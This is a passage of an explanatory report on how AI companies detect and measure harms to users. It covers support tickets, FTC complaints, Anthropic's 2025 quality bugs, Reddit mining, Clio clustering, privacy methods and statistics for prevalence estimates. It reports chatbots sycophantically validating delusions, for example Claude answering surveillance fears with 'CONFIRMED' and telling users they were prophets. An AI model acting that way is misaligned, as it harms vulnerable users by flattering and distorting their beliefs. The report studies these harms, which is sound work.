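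Brooks had done nearly everything a company could ask of someone reporting a harm, and OpenAI had already written publicly that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns. Yet the replies look as if someone, or some program, had matched his message to the nearest standard topic, ChatGPT's personality settings. One user's correspondence can't show how support usually handled such messages. When Fortune asked about Adler's findings, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, but this answer did not address the support team.

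Adler also ran Brooks's transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. According to Landymore, they flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent for praising Brooks's uniqueness. These figures would be more informative with results from ordinary conversations for comparison, since a helpful chatbot often agrees with people. Still, a support agent with access to these classifiers could have checked the transcripts Brooks was offering. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

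### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received in one year. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covered about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counted seven complaints to the FTC alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

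These cases are hard to find among the other complaints in the file, which FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) reproduces. Many people complained about charges, lost data or subscriptions they could not cancel. One person lost thousands to a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address.

Searching for words such as "gaslit" would not separate the cases well. Both the Pennsylvania user and someone who wanted substantial compensation for two hours of bad service used that word. Sorting by the sender's stated grievance could be worse. A person in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint" and asked for an injunction. A clerk might file this complaint under intellectual property, though it may be a sign that long conversations with ChatGPT had harmed the writer.

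The chatbot may also have helped write some complaints. One from Washington State, about a 57-minute conversation on 11 April 2025, is presented as testimony "from within the system itself". Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the complaints, partly because the FTC had removed the names.

The FTC stores complaints in its Consumer Sentinel database, which it shares with law enforcement agencies. It uses them to direct investigations and spot fraud trends but does not respond to each one, so even an early, accurate complaint may never lead to a change in the model. The Pennsylvania and Washington conversations both took place before OpenAI released HH.

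### Anthropic's three bugs

The three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 show how hard it can be to connect reports to a cause. Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic, which made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

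Two more bugs followed changes that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other, in the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips, sometimes made the system miss the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The average also understated how badly some users were affected. After one request went to the wrong server, a user's later requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual, which made their reports seem contradictory.

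Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. The company acknowledged that it had no clear way to link reports to its recent changes, and its privacy limits slowed the diagnosis further. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

User reports became more useful once Anthropic's engineers knew what to look for. After finding the word-selection bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, they noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the same fault. They rolled back the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, and the public incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), lists the discovery on the same day. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that users reach, and tools for investigating feedback while preserving privacy.

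An engineer can often confirm a bug of this kind by running the same code again. A delusion that develops over three weeks is much harder to reproduce, so the original conversations matter even more.

### Searching Reddit for harms

Companies can also look for complaints that nobody sent them. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a paper mostly by Google researchers, used a Gemini language model to find and sort descriptions of AI harms on the discussion site Reddit. Their method had five steps:

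1. They selected the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, then collected 5.7 million posts from those forums going back to January 2025.
2. The model picked out 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or serious anxiety about one.
3. It labelled each post by such things as who was affected and how severe the author thought the harm was, and wrote a short summary.
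4. It extracted brief descriptions from the summaries, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged similar ones until 43,000 remained.
5. It arranged the 20,000 most common descriptions into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and then assigned the posts to them.

The researchers gave the model no list of harms, which makes the method promising for finding new ones. They compared the model's categories with 24 risks from a list by MIT experts. The categories fully covered 13 of these risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3. They also included harms absent from the MIT list, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Ordinary user frustration appeared in 45 percent of the posts, and psychological distress and emotional harm in 14 percent.

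To test the second step, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Their results imply that 35 of the accepted posts were about AI harms and that one of the rejected posts was too. The paper therefore reports that the model found 97 percent of relevant posts, a measure called recall. But in the full collection, the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of those rejections was also wrong, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was closer to 80 percent. One error in the sample is too little evidence for a firm estimate of recall.

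The choice of forums may also exaggerate the growth in complaints, because it favours communities that were actively discussing AI harms at the end of the period. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

The method's biggest weakness for early warning is that it ranks descriptions by frequency. A harm that only a few people have noticed may not be among the 20,000 most common descriptions. The names of the 47 subcategories include neither delusions nor sycophancy, even though the model did extract sycophancy. A company using this method should also read a sample of the rare descriptions, especially those that first appear after an update.

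### What a rising count of incidents means

Incident databases collect cases that have already become public. The AI Incident Database contains more than 1,600 reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that has catalogued more than 17,000 incidents from the news. Both overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or diffuse harms.

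Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a rising count can mislead. More reports may mean that people are more willing to report a harm, that more people are using AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. The researchers recommend first writing a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. An analyst then estimates the trends in harm and exposure separately and places the result in one of four categories:

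| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Suppose cases of some harm rise from 100 to 150 in a year while the number of users doubles. Harm per user has fallen by a quarter, so the trend is "mitigating", although there were 50 more cases than the year before. If the evidence is too weak to estimate either trend, the analyst should call the question unclassifiable. The researchers recommend this when the top of experts' plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

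A few incident reports can greatly change estimates of harm. One case study used the AI Incident Database to examine how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations where US users sought support. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a language model's estimate of the harmful conversations behind them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 2025 entries were cases of individual people. Three others were broader accounts, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users, and these three probably supplied almost all of the increase. A company that publishes figures about a harm can therefore look much more dangerous than one that doesn't.

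The framework also needs a defined event to count, so somebody must first notice that a set of odd reports belongs together.

### Sorting the reports

A company needs one place where reports from all these channels end up. If a report suggests that someone is in immediate danger, it should go straight to the staff who handle individual cases. For the rest, the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a simple procedure:

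1. Record the exact model version, the date and the product. Staff should take these from the company's own records where they can, because users often don't know them. The Washington complaint named GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, though ChatGPT's default in April 2025 was GPT-4o, a name that itself covered several versions.
2. Group similar reports by what happened to the person, whatever the sender asked for. Brooks's message belongs with other accounts of delusions, even though support treated it as a question about settings. Staff should merge duplicates, since one person may write to support, a journalist and a regulator, and keep a group for reports they can't explain.
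3. Name an owner for each group, meaning one person who must find out what is going on. That person needs permission to read transcripts with the users' consent and a direct line to the people who train the model. When Altman forwarded the emails of March 2025, he sent them to several deputies.
4. Set a deadline for the owner to close the matter, investigate further or escalate it, and to write down why. It should fall before the next model update, so that the people approving the update know about the problem.

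Grouping reports can reveal patterns even when there are only a few. With help from the Human Line Project, Stanford researchers found recurring features in 19 sets of chatbot transcripts, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The chatbots encouraged users' sense of grandeur and used affectionate language, and misconceptions about AI sentience were common. Stanford researchers also recommend that companies share borderline cases with outside researchers, because such cases may give early warning. For the same reason, staff should not delete a report just because they are unsure what it means.

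### Comparing reports about two versions

Once staff have grouped the reports by version, they can check whether one kind of report became more common after an update. Drug safety researchers make a similar comparison using the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a given problem with the share for other drugs. There is no public evidence that an AI company uses this ratio, but companies could easily apply the same calculation to model versions.

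Suppose a company has 1,000 reports about a new model version, 30 of which mention distress. It has 4,000 about the old version, 20 of which mention distress. The ratio is:

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (20 ÷ 4,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

Distress therefore makes up six times as large a share of reports about the new version as of reports about the old one. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 3.4 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With a tenth as many reports, 3 of 100 would mention distress for the new version and 2 of 400 for the old. The ratio would still be 6, but the interval would run from about 1 to 35.

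The company can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people used each version, because the ratio compares reports rather than users. But this also means unrelated complaints can change it. If a billing fault brought in 2,000 more complaints about the new version, the share mentioning distress would fall to 1 percent and the ratio to 2, even if the number of distressed users stayed the same.

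Publicity can instead raise the ratio. Suppose 15 of the 30 people wrote only because they had read an article about chatbots and delusions. Without them, the new version's share would be 15 of 985, or about 1.5 percent, and the ratio would be about 3. All 15 may be telling the truth, but people who had the same experience with the old version had no article to prompt them to write.

This could easily have happened in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that month that accounts of "AI psychosis" had gone viral on social media. Many people would have learned the term just as they began using the new model, and their reports could have made it look worse than its predecessor. A company can reduce this problem by comparing reports from users of the old and new versions during the same weeks, while both are in use.

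## Searching conversations for harms nobody has defined

Reports and classifiers both depend on someone having already noticed a harm. A company can also look for unnoticed harms in the conversations it holds. Software can group a large sample of conversations by similarity, without anyone choosing the groups beforehand, and staff can then look through the groups for anything worrying.

The best-documented tool of this kind is Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic published in December 2024. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents it partly as a way to find "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody at the company had anticipated. Several other AI companies have built similar systems, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) ran its privacy tests on Clio because the others lacked the necessary documentation.

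### How Clio sorts conversations

A Clio run has six steps:

1. Staff take a random sample. They can draw whole conversations, which gives short and long ones the same chance, or draw individual replies and fetch the conversations around them, which favours long conversations.
2. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each answer, called a facet, is at most two sentences long. A program records simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
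3. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions.
4. An algorithm called k-means divides the positions into *k* clusters, a number that the analyst sets. It places *k* centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the assignments settle.
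5. A larger language model names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the description fits this cluster better than its neighbours.
6. The larger model groups similar clusters under broader headings. Analysts then browse the result as a tree or a map, which they can colour by language, growth rate or other features.

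Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The instructions in steps 2 and 5 tell the models to leave out private information, and the system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small group. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The automated check was right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

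The question in step 2 largely determines which harms an analyst can find. If the question is what the user asked for, the answer for the man who spends three weeks on a theory of the universe might be "help with a physics theory", and his conversation would join a cluster of physics questions. If it is how the chatbot responded to the user's ideas, the answer might be that it repeatedly called them a historic breakthrough. His conversation would then be grouped with others that got the same answer, whether they were about physics, prophecy or a business plan. In its main 2024 analysis, Anthropic asked what task the model had to perform, which is a good question for learning how people use Claude but a poor one for finding harm that comes from the model's replies.

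### Clio's accuracy and its use by safety staff

To test how well Clio sorts conversations, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial ones in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 percent on a second set about harmful topics, perhaps partly because Claude was evasive when writing them. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96 percent accurate. The errors were mainly in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which sometimes left topics out. About 3 percent of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

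Clio did well on familiar topics, but these tests don't measure how often it would reveal a rare harm that nobody expected, because the categories averaged about a thousand examples each and the researchers knew every category in advance.

Unlike Anthropic's researchers, its safety staff run Clio without the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorized people can see these results. In one run, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords about the same subject. Each conversation looked harmless, but together they revealed a spam operation. Other clusters exposed people reselling access to Claude and automated accounts producing sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them.

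Anthropic staff also ran Clio when they expected surprises. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff clustered a large sample of conversations that used this ability. They did the same with conversations about politics before that year's US elections. The computer-use analysis is the closest published precedent for searching an update for unknown problems. Anthropic did not describe what the staff found, and said only that they refined their safety measures and acted against some accounts.

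Clio can also reveal errors in existing classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and staff looked for clusters where this rating disagreed with the classifiers. They found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison helps only if Claude's rating reflects the harm. Its instructions give a friendly chat about books as an example of a 1, possible self-harm as a 4 and explicit threats as a 5. A cheerful conversation about a breakthrough in physics would probably get a 1 even if it was harming the user, and the classifiers would ignore it too, so the comparison would miss the harm.

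### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The published safety cases were mostly about users who broke Anthropic's rules. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic's researchers wrote with two outside academics, instead looked for harm to users. The researchers called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's *potential* to do this. They rated it on a four-level scale:

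| Level | Beliefs about reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model gives accurate information and corrects mistakes | The model helps users clarify their own values | Users keep control, and the model helps with technical or minor tasks |
| Mild | The model flatters or lets a small error pass | Users occasionally ask for its opinion on values | Users ask for advice on small decisions |
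| Moderate | The model validates questionable beliefs | The model becomes the judge of right and wrong | Users regularly hand over significant decisions |
| Severe | The model confirms delusions or invents information | Users systematically hand over moral judgement | Users hand over many decisions in different parts of life |

They used the same four levels for conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the model, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

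The sample was 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for potential harm and, where that potential was moderate or severe, looked for signs that the harm had happened. The researchers then used Clio's method to cluster descriptions of what the model and the users had done. They had chosen the broad kinds of harm in advance, but the clusters showed what forms they took.

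Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily, although other companies' models and users may differ. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

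The clusters were more informative than the rates. In one, Claude answered users' suspicions of surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. In another, it told users that they really were prophets or divine beings. Claude rarely invented false claims outright. Most often, it sycophantically agreed with something the user already believed. Users usually built on Claude's answers, and in most clusters their beliefs grew more extreme as the conversation went on. This closely resembles what people had reported about ChatGPT in spring 2025.

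In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions. Most still held the belief. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures probably understate the harm, because many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

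The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts "severe" as agreeing with a human's "moderate". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers warned against treating the rates as precise.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look for a trend, they used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

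A change in topics can't fully explain the trend, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models improved, people may also have given fewer ratings about simple mistakes, which would raise the share of other kinds of conversation. Even with these doubts, a monthly chart would have given Anthropic a reason to investigate in summer 2025, months before the researchers published theirs in January 2026.

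Users gave each thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a whole conversation, so their high approval of the affected conversations doesn't show whether they would have preferred more sceptical replies. The researchers therefore also examined a preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. That result is better than the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it means that training on the preference model's scores would not reliably remove the problem.

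Researchers have since used Clio for broader questions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with Anthropic, covered topics including friction between users and Claude, what users learned and their attitudes towards AI across 249,834 conversations. It also recorded which version of Claude each person was using. Staff can use this label to check whether a troubling cluster is larger in one version than another, but they need a proper comparison to tell whether the update caused the difference.

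### Rare, slow and unrecognized harms

If an update made a model encourage delusions in 0.01 percent of conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten such conversations. A cluster of just those ten would probably fall below the minimum size. If the minimum were 50, staff would need a sample of about 650,000 for a 97 percent chance of including at least 50 affected conversations, even if they all landed in one cluster. That run would cost only about $320 at 2024 prices.

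The ten conversations might not form their own cluster. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so they could be grouped with 90 ordinary conversations about physics. About five would then be among the 50 random summaries given to the naming model, which is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of them. An analyst would see a cluster called something like "Explain theories in physics" and not investigate it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

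Staff can improve their odds of finding affected conversations by narrowing the sample. Length is a good filter because staff can use it without guessing what the harm is. The severe clusters in *Who's in Charge?* also typically involved dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If one conversation in 50 is that long and all the affected ones are among them, filtering raises the affected share from 0.01 to 0.5 percent. A sample of 100,000 long conversations would contain about 500 affected ones. The filter would miss a harm that occurs in short conversations, so staff should also try filtering by other features, such as personal topics or late-night use.

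Slow changes are harder to find because Clio summarizes each conversation separately. If the man with the theory starts a new chat every evening, each chat gets its own two-sentence summary, and none would record that his sleep has fallen from seven hours to three. *Who's in Charge?* could also examine only single transcripts because of privacy rules. Allan Brooks's case poses the opposite problem, since two sentences would have had to cover a conversation of more than a million words. Anthropic's safety staff can link results to accounts, so they could in principle put one person's conversations in order and look for a change, but this would intrude much further on that person's privacy.

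Even a large, accurate cluster is useless if nobody recognizes the harm in it. One of the thousands that Anthropic found in 2024 was named "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". Tamkin and colleagues presented it as an interesting use of Claude, alongside a cluster about running role-playing games. They may well have been right, but the name would be the same if Claude had been telling some of these users that their dreams were prophecies, because the model that names clusters is told to assume neither good nor bad faith. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to ask a second question about Claude's replies, ideally one chosen by someone with clinical training.

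### Privacy guarantees and what they cost

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and its developers could not offer a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system at Google that does. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let *M* be the system, *x* and *x′* two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and *E* any possible set of results. The guarantee is:

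P[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + δ

With δ close to zero, adding or removing one person's conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Urania does this by adding random noise to the cluster centres, cluster sizes and keyword counts. It skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

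Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Urania covered 72 percent of the copy's topics at the weakest privacy setting and 8 percent at the strongest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but rare ones seem most likely to have done so, since noise affects small counts most. Urania also takes its keywords from a list of about 200, which may not contain a word for a new harm.

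Even Urania's strongest privacy setting allows a good deal of leakage in theory. Its three main values of ε add up to 4, so one conversation could make some result up to 55 times as likely. The guarantee also applies only to single conversations, and someone in a spiral may have dozens. A company using Urania for early warning would lose most of what it wants to see, and the protection would be weakest for the people it is worried about. Urania is better suited to statistics that a company plans to publish.

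Simpler precautions can prevent the most obvious leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in a set of 3,000 artificial conversations and checked whether they appeared in cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also removed 41 percent of the clusters. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. Mehta did not test Clio, whose models are instructed to leave such details out.

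Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and found that an attacker could recover a target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The risk has become more pressing because Anthropic presented a pilot programme in August 2026 that lets outside researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Outside auditors for the programme could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Peter Kairouz, one of Annamalai's colleagues on the study, also worked on Urania.

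A company can intrude less on users by analysing only what its model wrote. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detectors for psychological risk that run on the chatbot's replies and ignore the user's messages, although the replies often repeat what the user said. This suits harms such as sycophancy, where the replies are the problem. Staff would check the detectors on artificial or public conversations instead of routinely reading flagged ones, so the detectors' estimated probabilities may not hold for real users. The paper also warns against using a detection to judge any particular person, so the method would help a company examine its model but not find someone who needs help.

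### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

While researchers were developing ways to avoid reading conversations, OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox (2026) reported this in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the news site 404 Media, based on leaked documents and prompts he had seen. The contractors' job is to improve ChatGPT's replies, including by making them less sycophantic.

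According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer summarizes what the user wanted and then rates several possible replies from one to seven. The reviewer also sees a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which can include personal details and sometimes a location. In several of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

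OpenAI said that reviewers don't see usernames and that a program called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses and other identifying details before review. It acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual details, especially in short conversations. OpenAI did not directly answer whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. After the story came out, it pointed to a page on its website where it says that people may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that permits this is on by default for individual users, and turning it off does not protect earlier conversations.

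Anthropic confirmed that people review Claude conversations too, but only those of users who have opted in. Google also uses human reviewers and, according to International Business Times, discloses this more clearly than OpenAI. Meta's contractors have seen personal information in chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what they see and has strict rules for handling that information.

Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's checks on users who may be dangerous, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Its reviewers could still help spot new harms, because they read the replies closely and may notice a change in the summary of past interactions that Clio's separate summaries would miss. If 300 reviewers each read 50 conversations a day, a pattern in 0.01 percent of conversations would come up once or twice a day, usually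 to different reviewers. Each might dismiss it as one odd user, so their observations should go to the same place as the company's other reports.

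## Measuring how common a harm is and whether an update caused it

Staff can learn from a cluster of worrying conversations that a harm exists. Before they decide what to do about the model, they also need to know how many users the harm affects and whether an update made it more common. Both are hard to establish for something as rare as psychosis. Even a slightly inaccurate detector can raise more false alarms than there are real cases, and other things usually change in the same month as the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the update caused an increase.

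### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. OpenAI counted both users and messages:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15%, counting explicit signs of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, counting explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
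| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. These numbers can't be added together because some users showed more than one kind of sign.

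To produce the estimates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then measured how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. The mental health guide also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07 percent figure is for possible emergencies, so it may not include someone who is calm but holds one grand false belief about physics.

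The figures cover a single week, so they don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would still be 0.07 percent. If they were different people each week, it could reach 3.6 percent of a stable group of users.

OpenAI called the numbers its best current estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It also said it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It did not say in the post how often its detector was wrong or whether it had corrected the estimates for those errors.

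Many of these people would have been unwell even without ChatGPT. Platformer noted that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, and that 12.6 percent of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. ChatGPT's 0.15 percent is far lower, but that doesn't mean its users are healthier, because the figure covers one week, users of all ages around the world, and only what they typed.

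### The missing figure for the spring

No comparable estimate for spring 2025 is public. Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* that Adler called OpenAI's figures a "great first step" but criticized the company for publishing them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". The other results in OpenAI's post don't provide an estimate for that spring either, because the improvements it measured in real traffic were relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5, by which time GPT-4o was no longer the default.

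The most likely reason is that nobody was counting these conversations in the spring. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times as writing that "OpenAI did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". If OpenAI has kept enough conversations from the spring, it could still produce an estimate by running the same detector on samples from then and from October. The detector needs to be the same because OpenAI warned that measurements made with different versions of its tools may not be comparable.

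OpenAI may also have withheld an unfavorable estimate. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quoted Adler's earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. An estimate showing that the rate had been three times as high in April, for example, would have helped the people suing OpenAI. But there is no public evidence that the company has such an estimate.

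A company can avoid this problem by setting aside a random sample of conversations from each model version, with names removed and access restricted. When staff later discover a harm, they can build a detector and run it on the old samples. This reduces users' privacy, because the company must keep some conversations longer than it otherwise would.

### False alarms and rare harms

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Its *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, which sounds excellent, and a company runs it on 800 million users, 0.07 percent of whom are real cases:

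- Of 560,000 real cases, it flags 95 percent, or 532,000.
- Of the other 799.4 million users, it wrongly flags 1 percent, or about 8 million.
- In total it flags about 8.5 million people, of whom about 6 percent are real cases.

If the company published the flagged share as its estimate, it would report 1.07 percent, about 15 times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier is wrong:

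prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.01066 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00066 ÷ 0.94, or 0.07 percent.

The formula gives the right answer only because the example's specificity is exactly 99 percent. If it were really 98.9 percent and staff still used 99, they would get 0.18 percent, two and a half times the true rate. If it were 99.1 percent, they would get a negative number. To measure specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, staff would need to check about 3.8 million people known not to be cases, which no company will do by hand.

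An easier method is to have clinicians read the conversations of a random sample of the users the classifier flagged. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about 125 real cases. That would put the prevalence between roughly 0.06 and 0.08 percent, assuming that the clinicians are right and that the classifier catches 95 percent of cases. The second assumption is hard to check because only about one in 28,000 of the users it did not flag would be a missed case. And 94 percent of the people whose conversations the clinicians read would not have the problem.

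A second classifier can reduce how much reviewers have to read. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 86 percent of the users flagged by both would be real cases. In practice, both would probably make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who is writing dialogue for a character with mania.

### How many users a comparison needs

To find out whether an update raised the rate, staff compare a group of users on the new version with a group on the old one. The usual standard is 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. If the versions don't differ, the test will wrongly report a difference one time in 20, and if they differ by the amount staff are looking for, it will detect this four times in five. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

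n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates on the old and new versions, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. Because the difference between the rates is squared, a small difference needs an enormous test:

| Change to detect | Users per group with a perfect detector | Users per group with the classifier above |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, from 0.07% to 0.14% | about 34,000 | about 394,000 |
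| Rise of a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077% | about 2.35 million | about 38 million |

The last two columns differ because the classifier's false alarms add eight million healthy people to the count. Random variation in that number hides a small change in the real cases.

ChatGPT has enough users for any of these tests, though a smaller company may not. Among 800 million weekly users, even a 10% rise in the number with signs of psychosis or mania would be another 56,000 people in a week.

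A test with too few users can also miss a real increase in harm. With 5,000 users in each group, staff would expect three or four cases on the old version and seven on a new version that had doubled the rate. They would usually find no statistically significant difference, and someone in a hurry to release the update might report that it had passed.

### What OpenAI and MIT learned about heavy users

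The joint project by OpenAI and MIT is still one of the most complete public attempts to link ChatGPT's behaviour to its users' wellbeing. One researcher described the work to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

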